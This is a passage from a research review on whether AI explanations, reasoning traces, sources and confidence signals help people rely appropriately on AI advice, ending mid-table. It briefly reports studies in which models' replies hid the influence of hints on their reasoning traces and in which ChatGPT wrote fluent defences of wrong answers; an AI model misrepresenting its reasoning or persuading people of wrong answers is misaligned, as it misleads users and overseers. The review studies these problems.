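### Explanations as a sign of competence

Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested whether the mere presence of an explanation raises trust by adding explanations that contained no information to a program that recommended meals. They found that these empty explanations led to levels of trust similar to those for real ones. However, they had only 30 participants in three groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference between the two kinds of explanation. A result from Lai and Tan's fake-review experiment is consistent with their finding. According to Cau and Spano's summary, participants who saw the AI's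 answers with feature-based explanations were about as accurate as participants who were simply told that the AI performed well.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, provide stronger evidence that explanations can increase acceptance of both right and wrong advice. They recruited 1,626 people and chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as a person working alone, so that copying it would bring little benefit. In two tasks, participants judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative, and the AI was right on 84% of them. In a third, they answered 20 questions from a law school admission test, and the AI was right on 65%.

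Everyone who had help from the AI saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short argument for the AI's answer to the test question. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Those who judged reviews got an extra bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they could not do by accepting every AI answer.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, which was better than either people or the AI did alone. When they also saw highlighted words as an explanation, they were right 88% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the book reviews or the law questions either.

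These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. We would expect this pattern if explanations mainly persuade people, and it fits the large discrimination loss that Guo and colleagues found in the law task.

The explanations were persuasive partly because they were one-sided. The software highlighted the words that had led the AI to its answer. If a beer review began with praise and ended with disappointment, a participant might read the highlighted praise and never reach the ending. For the law questions, one of the researchers wrote an argument for every option in the same tone, so the AI's wrong answers came with arguments that sounded as competent as those for its right ones.

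Bansal and colleagues tried to fix this by highlighting evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was below a certain level. This applied to 25 of the 50 reviews in each set, including seven of the eight that the AI got wrong. People agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. People who doubt the AI still have to find the right answer themselves, and they also have to catch the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

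Book reviews were an exception. For these, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. Participants found out after each review whether they had been right, so they could see the AI's obvious mistakes and learn to rely on it less. More of them also said they had ignored its help.

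Matschak and colleagues studied how people think when explanations mislead them. They had 200 people judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. About half saw a chart of how the car's features had influenced the AI's answer. The researchers altered the data so that the AI was right only half the time, and participants never learned how well they were doing. On average, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to its right one 0.6 times, so they would have done slightly better by keeping their first answers.

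People who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the result. People who trusted it more, or held it more responsible, followed more of its wrong advice. But among people with equal trust and equal views on its responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent followed less wrong advice. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations help people scrutinise the advice but also make them more willing to leave the decision to the AI.

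The data support this conclusion only weakly, because the researchers randomised only whether people saw the chart. Seeing it correlated at about .10 with trust in the AI's competence and about .11 with following wrong advice, and neither correlation is statistically significant in a sample of 200. The stronger correlations are all between ratings people gave after the task, or between those ratings and their behaviour. People inclined to trust the AI from the start may have followed more of its mistakes and also rated it as transparent.

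### Why higher trust does not show that explanations help

Explanations can raise users' trust without improving their decisions, so a rise in trust alone doesn't show that a company's explanations help its users.

Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested an AI that predicted where crimes would happen. Participants saw its choice of location explained in text, in a graphic, in both or not at all, and also read invented notes from a police investigation. Retired police officers who saw text and graphics together said they trusted the AI more, but they did not make better decisions. None of the explanations led to more appropriate trust, either among the officers or among the 180 participants with no police experience. The result for the officers is very uncertain because there were only 12 of them,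 about three in each of the four conditions.

Even when explanations improve decisions, people may just be copying a better decision-maker. Bansal and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments in which explanations had made people more accurate, and found that in nearly all of them the AI alone did better than the people it helped. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the AI 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. Participants would have scored about 12 percentage points higher if they had accepted every AI answer without reading the explanations.

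Such improvements still have some value. Someone who does barely better than chance is better off being right three times out of four, whatever persuaded her to follow the AI's advice. But the benefit then comes from the AI's accuracy, and the company could provide much of it by telling users truthfully how accurate the AI is.

People's opinions of explanations are also a poor guide to whether the explanations improve decisions. On the law questions, 63% of participants found the AI's help useful when it came with explanations that gave both sides in uncertain cases, compared with 45% of those who saw only its answer and confidence, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A product team that relied on users' opinions would probably choose the explanations and believe they had improved decisions.

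The inference is especially risky when an explanation makes people less likely to challenge a decision about themselves. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine losing in court after a ruling made with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked in general, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. The press release on the research, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026), reports these averages on seven-point scales:

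| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached this recommendation) |

The explanations increased emotional trust, although Glikson and Woolley linked transparency mainly to cognitive trust. The researchers attribute the increase to fairness. People who got an explanation felt that the court respected them, and this feeling accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Feeling respected may therefore be another way that explanations build trust, at least for people who are subject to a decision rather than those who use an AI to make one. Respect is also a reason in itself to give explanations, since people are entitled to know why a court ruled against them.

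In the experiment, a general explanation of how the AI works reduced participants' intention to appeal nearly as much as reasons for the specific recommendation did, even though a general explanation cannot show whether the AI got a particular case right. Courts correct their mistakes through appeals, so if explanations discourage people from appealing against wrong rulings as much as against right ones, more wrong rulings will stand. Because participants only imagined the ruling, the experiment cannot show whether real litigants would give up appeals they ought to win.

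### Making answers cheap to check

Defenders of explanations can reply that most of these experiments tested explanations that gave people little help in checking the AI's answers. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five experiments with 731 people who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. The AI named an exit, and in some versions it also showed the path to that exit as an explanation. Following a marked path through a large maze is much quicker than solving the maze, and if the path goes through a wall, the AI's answer is wrong.

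These explanations reduced overreliance in hard mazes but not in easy ones, where people could quickly find the exit themselves. Overreliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money people could earn by being right. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. On this view, people may accept an AI's mistakes because checking an answer would take more time than the answer is worth, and not necessarily because they are gullible or lazy.

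In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2024) offer a general explanation for why so many experiments have had disappointing results. They argue that an explanation helps people make better decisions than they or the AI would alone only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations do not let them do this. For example, a list of feature weights can show how much a used car's mileage influenced the AI's price estimate, but a user who does not know how mileage affects a car's value cannot tell whether that weight is right.

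The results make more sense by this standard. A participant shown highlighted words in a beer review still has to read the rest of it. A good argument for one answer to a law school question does not rule out the other three. Nobody can verify a loan or crime forecast when they have to decide, because the borrower has not yet repaid or defaulted and the crime has not yet happened. The fact-checks that pointed to contradicting evidence came closer to meeting the standard, since a reader with access to the evidence could judge it for herself.

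The counterfactuals tested by Cau and Spano improved decisions about loans even though they didn't let people verify whether an applicant would repay, so they look like a counterexample. They may have helped just by getting people to follow the AI when it was right. Partial checks may also help. A loan officer who reads that $5,000 more in income would have changed the AI's advice learns that the case was close and can look at it more carefully. An explanation may also reveal an error in the data, such as a missing zero in an applicant's income, even though nobody can verify the forecast.

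People may not check an answer even when it is easy to check. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs meant to make people think before they accepted an AI's advice. The 199 participants chose which ingredient of a meal to replace to cut carbohydrates without spoiling the flavour. Depending on the version, they had to make their own choice first, wait for the AI's advice, or click to see it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing advice and an explanation straight away.

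The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. Cau and Spano found no significant difference by this trait in accuracy or mental effort, but they showed the AI's advice immediately, without trying to make anyone think first. They also cite warnings from several later studies that asking people to answer before they see the advice may improve results only by bringing their answers closer to the AI's, including when the AI is wrong.

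Participants in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. A company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would therefore probably reject the designs that best protected users from the AI's mistakes.

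## Experiments on explanations written by language models

Language models usually explain their answers, even when nobody asks. Designers do not have to add explanations separately, because the model writes them in the same fluent prose as the answer. These explanations give reasons to think the answer is correct, but they may not describe how the model reached it.

Explanations written by language models could help users, since most people can follow a paragraph more easily than a chart of feature weights. But a language model can also write a good paragraph defending a wrong answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why a wrong answer was the correct one, and the explanations it wrote resembled its ordinary replies.

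### Rationales, reasoning traces, summaries and sources

Four kinds of text could accompany a chatbot's advice that a tenant may use her deposit to cover the last month's rent.

- A *post-hoc rationale* justifies the answer after the fact. It might be a paragraph on why the law lets tenants use a deposit this way.
- A *reasoning trace* is the intermediate text that the model produces before its final answer. It can be long and include false starts, such as a passage on commercial leases that the model then drops.
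- A *summary of a trace* is a shorter and tidier version, which a different model may write.
- *Sources* are links to outside material, such as the statute or a housing office's website.

A reasoning trace is an incomplete record of how a model reached its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted hints into the traces of three models. The hints reliably changed the models' answers, which shows that traces affect what a model concludes, but the models' replies did not mention this influence when they were asked about it. Earlier research had found biased answers whose traces never mentioned the bias. A user could therefore read a whole trace, find nothing wrong with it, and still not know what decided the answer.

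Most users of the leading American chatbots never see the model's raw reasoning. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) lists Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3 among the models whose APIs return the raw reasoning.

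*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared raw reasoning traces from DeepSeek's R1 model with summaries and post-hoc explanations of them. People rated the raw traces as the hardest to understand and the most frustrating to read, although they worked best for training other models.

### Explanations and sources in answers to factual questions

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of those.

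Questioning the chatbot further hardly helped. Participants repeated the tasks with suggested prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases, though their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8. Their comments suggested that the explanation, contradictions in it, and sources affected their reliance. Across both rounds, participants overcame a wrong answer from ChatGPT 11 times, seven of them after checking sources.

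Kim and colleagues' main experiment, which was preregistered, tested these features on 308 American adults. Each participant had help from an invented AI called Theta in answering eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta's answers varied in whether they were correct, whether they included an explanation, and whether they included three clickable sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, so Theta was right half the time, but participants did not know this. They could open the sources but not search the internet.

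| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

An explanation on its own raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by about 5. Sources on their own raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Explanations therefore increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike, while sources made reliance more appropriate.

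Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. Explanations raised the average rating from 2.6 for right answers and 2.8 for wrong ones to 5.5 out of 7 for both. Explanations also made participants less curious. When Theta was right and gave no sources, 71% wanted to ask a follow-up question after an answer without an explanation, but only 28% did after an answer with one.

People agreed with answers shown on their own more often when these were wrong, because the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test got right. The experiment therefore covers cases where a user's own hunch supports the AI's mistake. People might catch more mistakes on questions where their hunches are better.

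Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil said that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when the explanation was consistent. Because the contradictions arose naturally in three particular questions, some of the difference may come from the questions themselves. The 70% agreement is still sobering, since the explanations were only a paragraph long and needed no special knowledge to follow.

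### Sources that people open and sources that they only see

In Kim and colleagues' study, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, participants who opened one got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not and 19.5% when Theta was wrong and gave no sources. The participants who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and they spent about twice as long on each question. Although the sources tended to be accurate, these participants still got most of the questions wrong when Theta had answered incorrectly.

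All of those links led to real and relevant pages. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, also tested bad links. In a preregistered experiment, 4,927 people representative of American adults read answers that Google's AI had written on topics such as inflation and vaccines. Some answers had references, some of which were broken or invented. References raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and it made no difference whether the references were valid.

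This result and Kim and colleagues' seem to conflict because the two experiments measured different things. Li and Aral asked people how accurate, complete and trustworthy an answer seemed, but did not test whether they could spot a false one. Kim and colleagues' ratings also show that sources make an answer look better. Adding sources to a bare wrong answer raised the rating of its justification from 2.8 to 3.9, but also made people less likely to agree with the answer. Sources can make a response look better to everyone and still help the minority who read them to reject it.

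People who already trust an AI may be the least likely to look at its evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking study, participants with more trust in the AI followed its advice more (a correlation of .43) and used the evidence less (−.29). One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Li and Aral likewise found that people with more trust in AI search spent less time on its results, though they clicked more.

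A designer can respond by making the evidence easier to reach. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a data analysis chatbot that attaches a citation to each claim, which opens a small window showing the steps and results behind it. People tended to judge correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation, and incorrect claims as less accurate with citations than with no explanation or with the program code for the analysis. The code contained the same kind of evidence, but readers had to extract it themselves. This fits the maze experiments, in which explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking an answer much quicker than solving the problem.

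Another approach is to tell users what is wrong with an answer. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed people pairs of answers to the same question, one of them based on better material. Participants said which answer they trusted more, then judged the same pair again with notes on the answers' sources, the support for each statement, or the topics left out. They favoured the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them.

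The notes were always truthful, and some were blunt, such as one warning that an answer had "no traceable origin". This help makes it more surprising that people failed to favour the better answer in 135 cases. Some preferred the weaker answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice, and some thought sources were irrelevant to matters of opinion, such as the best Marvel film. The results are also less reliable than 300 comparisons would suggest, because only 21 people took part and six of them supplied 60% of the data. Real systems cannot always identify which of their answers lack support, and a warning may not change what people do. PaperTrail marked unsupported claims and lowered trust, but Martin-Boyle and colleagues detected no change in reliance.

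### Persuasive wording

If explanations work mainly by persuading, a more forceful explanation should make people follow the AI more. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment with 320 people (*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 2026). Half predicted whether students would pass a class, and the other half whether people earned more than a certain income. Each participant made 20 predictions and got feedback after each one. Participants saw the AI's prediction either alone or with an explanation written by a language model in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

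People relied on the AI significantly more with neutral explanations than with none. More forceful wording did not steadily increase reliance, which seemed to taper off with the extreme version, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions, although Marusich and colleagues had expected it to fall as the wording became more persuasive.

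In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions had risen at least as much as reliance on right ones. This would cancel the accuracy people should have gained by following the AI more often, since it was right about 70% of the time. About 30% of people who saw the prediction alone did better than the AI, compared with 31% with neutral explanations and 23% with the two persuasive kinds. This difference could be due to chance.

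These explanations all argued for the AI's actual prediction. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues (2025) in which deliberately deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than accurate ones did. An ordinary paragraph of reasons seems persuasive enough to raise reliance, and a company that wants people to follow its product's advice would gain little from more insistent prose.

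### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the same kind of help can fail on one task and work well on another. Their three studies covered visual puzzles, in which people chose the shape that completed a pattern in a grid, and logic questions from a law school admission test, as in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

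One study showed people an AI's help in stages and found that its answers and explanations can affect people's accuracy and confidence differently. On the visual puzzles, a language model's explanations did not make people more accurate than the AI's answer alone. People who saw the probabilities that the AI assigned to the possible answers were the most accurate, and they most often reached the right answer when the AI's was wrong. But the difference in accuracy between them and people who saw only the AI's answer was not statistically significant.

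Explanations did better on the logic questions. People who saw a language model's explanations were the most accurate and recovered most often from the AI's mistakes. They did better than people who saw the AI's probabilities or explanations written by experts.

The logic result is hard to reconcile with that of Bansal and colleagues, who found that explanations did not make people more accurate on questions from the same test. The difference may be due to who wrote the explanations. In the earlier experiment, a researcher wrote an equally competent argument for every option, so the wording did not reveal which answer was correct. A language model defending a wrong answer to a logic question may leave a gap or contradict the passage, and a careful reader can notice. This could explain Cohen and colleagues' result, but comparing the two experiments cannot establish that their participants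 caught mistakes this way.

### Whether reasoning traces help or only persuade

Palod and colleagues tested explanations on people who could not easily check the answers. They showed high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

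About 25 people saw each of five versions: the answer alone, or the answer with R1's trace, a summary of the trace, a rationale arguing that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. The last column of the table gives false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in points | False trust |
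|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| One-sided rationale | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

Readers can check the figures for wrong answers against the others. People with a trace accepted 64.5% of all answers, and 41.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong, so accepted wrong answers made up 27% of all the answers they saw. Since half of all the answers were wrong, they accepted 54% of the wrong ones.

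Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided rationales raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their table does not support either conclusion for traces. Compared with no explanation, a trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was as wide with a trace as with arguments for and against. d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones regardless of how readily they accept answers, was slightly higher with traces (0.57) than with arguments for and against (0.54), and was 0.16 with no explanation.

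The paper's introduction states that traces and one-sided rationales significantly increased false trust over the baseline, but false trust was highest in the group with no explanation. The one-sided rationale was the only version with which people accepted more wrong answers than with no explanation, by about 4 points.

Other results in the paper support Palod and colleagues' worry more strongly. Participants accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56% versus 67%). A trace that makes sense to a reader may therefore be a poor sign that the answer is right. However, participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

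The same ratings show that people can tell little about where an explanation comes from. In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided rationale helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for the trace. But a different model had written the rationale afterwards, without reporting on R1's reasoning.

Showing arguments for and against an answer still looks promising, because it led to the lowest acceptance of wrong answers and a modest rise in acceptance of right ones. Bansal and colleagues had tried a similar approach, highlighting evidence for the opposite answer when the AI was unsure, but accuracy did not improve significantly. Palod and colleagues asked readers only whether an answer was right, so a doubtful reader could say no without having to find the correct answer.

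According to Conklin and North's summary, people in another experiment, by Fernandes and colleagues (2026), thought more highly of the AI's help when they saw its reasoning, but performed no better. This makes it less likely that reasoning traces are a reliable aid.

### The format of the reasoning

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats for showing a model's reasoning. GPT-5 generated all six for the same problems. The researchers planted a single mistake in some of the reasoning and asked 50 people to find it. A false alarm is a report of a mistake in reasoning that had none.

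| Format | Preferred overall by | Found the planted mistake | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Several attempts, with the majority answer | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

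Plain steps worked best, but slightly more people preferred the format that began with a plan. Participants most often said the series of smaller problems was best for locating errors, although it led to the most false alarms. Headings and plans may make reasoning look well organised without making a wrong step easier to see.

These percentages are based on little data. Each participant saw each format only once in this part of the study, either with or without a mistake, so the differences in false alarms reflect only a handful of judgements. The formats were also not tested in quite the same way, because on the factual questions Lim and colleagues could plant mistakes only in the last two formats in the table.

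*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch, among 204 people, between the format people preferred and the one that left them better calibrated. It compared ordinary text with a diagram of a language model's reasoning, in which lines connect each claim to the claims that support or oppose it. On verbal problems, the diagram improved calibration, but people found it more demanding and less satisfying. On visual problems, it made calibration worse, but people found it more engaging and helpful.

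The effort of reading a diagram may explain part of this. Buçinca and colleagues had found less overreliance, but also poor ratings, for designs that made people think first, and a diagram that takes work to read could act in the same way. In support of this, Wang and colleagues found that the diagram helped more on verbal problems when the questions were harder and when people tended to think analytically. Effort would not explain why an engaging diagram did harm on visual problems. Readers may have checked whether the diagram was consistent with itself instead of comparing it with the picture.

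Highlighting is a simpler aid with the same weakness as one-sided arguments. Conklin and North report that marking the key facts in a model's reasoning can help users recognise correct answers but can also make incorrect ones more persuasive.

### Why the results differ

The user's ability to check the answer probably matters most. The passage in a logic question contains everything needed to solve it, so an explanation can point the reader to a sentence that determines the answer. An explanation of a visual puzzle has to describe shapes in words, and reading the description and picturing the shapes takes at least as long as examining the grid.

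In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who said they knew how to solve a problem judged 80% of answers correctly with no explanation and 64% with a trace. Among those who said they could not solve it, the figure rose from 47% to 59%. A trace might distract experts and help novices, but few judgements came from people who said they knew the solution.

The wrong explanations also came from different sources. Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to defend wrong answers, while Palod and colleagues used mistakes that R1 had made on its own. When a model gets a hard problem wrong, its trace may be confused, with hesitations and changes of direction that could warn even a reader who cannot follow the physics. A summary would remove much of that warning. This would explain the smaller gap that Palod and colleagues found with summaries, but nobody has tested it directly.

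As in the earlier worked example, which design looks best can depend on how often the AI is wrong. The acceptance rates in Kim and colleagues' experiment imply the following accuracy for people using an AI that is right half the time, as Theta was, and for people using one that is right 80% of the time, if they behaved the same way with both.

| What came with the answer | User's accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | User's accuracy, AI right 80% of the time |
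|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.5% | 58.1% |
| Explanation | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| Sources | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| Explanation and sources | 51.5% | 68.5% |

With the weaker AI, sources alone work best and explanations alone add little. With the better AI, explanations and sources together work best, and explanations alone work slightly better than sources alone. Explanations alone start to work better than sources alone when the AI is right about 75% of the time. Researchers often make the AI wrong in half of the cases so that they can observe enough mistakes, which makes persuasive explanations look worse than they would with a more accurate product. The calculation again treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad.

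Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. In Palod and colleagues' study, each figure for wrong answers is based on about 100 judgements. With so few, a difference of up to about 14 points between two versions could easily arise by chance, and the main text reports no significance tests. The fall from 54% to 47% with arguments for and against is well within that range, and the rise from 60% to 75% in right answers accepted with a trace is only just outside it. An experiment with four wrong answers per person would need roughly 180 people in each condition, instead of 25, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 54% to 47%.

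## Experiments on reliability: observed errors, stated accuracy and expressed uncertainty

An explanation gives users reasons for an answer, but users may also want to know how often the system is right. A tenant could catch her chatbot citing a law that does not exist (an observed error), read on the company's website that it gets 90% of legal questions right (stated accuracy), or see "I'm not sure, but" before an answer (expressed uncertainty). She can use an accuracy figure only to decide how often to rely on the system, while observed errors and expressed uncertainty may also help her decide which answers to doubt.

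### Errors that users see

Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, asked students to spot a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students initially assumed the aid was reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had told them why the aid might err. Knowing the reason increased trust and reliance, even when the extra trust was unwarranted. Students who know that shadows can look like soldiers may excuse a mistake, but they still don't know how often the aid makes one.

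In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave that name to the tendency to reject an algorithm in favour of a less accurate human. In five experiments with 2,367 people, participants predicted either how well business students had done or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions, and people's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's for the students and 90–97% larger for the airline passengers.

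Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or a human's, usually their own. Before choosing, some had seen how the model performed, some how the human did, some both and some neither.

In all four experiments that varied whether people saw the model's results, those who saw them were less likely to bet on the model. Of the people who saw both the model's and the human's results, 83% saw the model do better. Even those who saw the model do better chose it less often than people who had not seen its results, though the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four experiments.

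People had good reason to lose some trust in the model. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. The researchers had described the model as sophisticated, but its predictions of a student's rank were off by about 23 percentile points on average. However, people who had seen the model's results were wrong to be about as confident in the human as in the model. Most of them bet on the human, whose predictions were worse.

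Participants also had to make a single choice for the whole set of predictions, which in the experiments on business students meant ten in a row. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) later found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A chatbot user has more control than that, because she can accept one answer and reject the next.

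Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgement. They point out that much of the evidence for a general aversion to algorithms comes from matters of taste, such as jokes and films, or from people who had just seen an algorithm err.

A failure can affect trust more than a run of successes, so trust may recover slowly. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested aids for diagnosing faults in a simulated control task and found that bad experiences with an aid had stronger effects than good ones.

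The timing of a failure also affects trust, although trust may develop differently over time with robots than with software. Desai and colleagues (2013) had people operate a robot whose reliability dropped at different points in a run, and repeatedly asked them how much they trusted it. Early failures lowered trust during the run, but a questionnaire at the end did not show this loss. Showing people how confident the robot was changed how they divided control between themselves and the robot, independently of their trust.

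People's estimates of a system's accuracy do not always improve with experience. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had 107 people check whether a system had found the human faces in 90 pictures. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes the system had drawn around faces. The system was right 80% of the time throughout, but participants' average estimate of its accuracy fell between the first 30 pictures and the last 30.

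People who corrected the boxes had a more negative view of how the system had changed. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember errors better when they spend time fixing them. The paper's abstract states that giving feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but in this experiment neither differed significantly between people who corrected boxes and people who only marked results. Both effects had appeared in an earlier version of the experiment.

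In two further experiments, a system sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and some participants could change which words it treated as important. Here participants thought the system became more accurate over time, although it did not. Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference arose because a missed face is clearly an error, whereas the importance of a word is partly a matter of opinion.

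### Robots that people follow after seeing them fail

People sometimes keep doing what a robot asks after they have lost trust in it. Salem and colleagues (2015) invited 40 people into a house where a robot either worked properly or made obvious mistakes. It then made odd requests, such as throwing away unopened letters or pouring orange juice into a plant pot. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked. Their willingness depended more on the type of request, including whether its effects could be undone.

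Robinette and colleagues (2016) staged an emergency to test whether people would follow a robot. The robot first guided each of 26 people to a meeting room, navigating badly for half of them. Then a fire alarm went off and artificial smoke filled the corridor. All 26 followed the robot instead of leaving the way they had come in.

Participants may have felt no real danger in either experiment. They knew they were taking part in research and could reasonably assume the researchers would not let them burn or make them ruin a stranger's belongings. If so, they were relying on the researchers' judgement more than the robot's.

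Despite this objection, the questionnaires remain a poor guide to behaviour. Salem and colleagues' participants said they trusted the faulty robot less, but those ratings would have been a wrong forecast of how they behaved. Ratings can also reflect more than a robot's competence, since people sometimes like a robot better when it errs.

Other research suggests that people do respond to how well a robot performs. Freedy and colleagues (2007) found that people supervising a simulated military robot adjusted how much they relied on it according to its competence, but the study had only 12 participants.

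### Stated accuracy and confidence scores

A company can tell users how accurate its system is before they use it. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested the effect of such statements by having people predict, with a model's help, whether speed daters would want to see each other again. They varied the accuracy they claimed for the model. Halfway through, participants learned how accurate they and the model had been.

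Both the claimed and the observed accuracy affected how much people said they trusted the model and how often they switched to its prediction. But the claim had less influence once people had seen the model's results. An exaggerated accuracy figure may therefore do the most harm when users never find out whether the answers were right.

A confidence score for each answer can be more useful than one figure for the whole system, as long as answers with high scores are right more often. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) showed these scores to people predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. People followed the AI more when its confidence was high, so their trust was better calibrated, but their decisions were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that for decisions to improve, the person also needs knowledge that the AI lacks. If both are likely to be wrong on the same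 cases, the user is right to doubt the AI when its score is low, but her own guess is no better.

Confidence scores look more useful in the beer-review experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where people who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either people or the AI alone. Perhaps they could catch the AI's mistakes by reading the review, while people given a few facts about a stranger's job and education had little chance of noticing something the AI had missed.

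### Uncertainty in words

Chatbots seldom show confidence scores, so users have to judge from the wording. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people relied on an answer that followed a particular phrase. These are some of the results:

| Words before the answer | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
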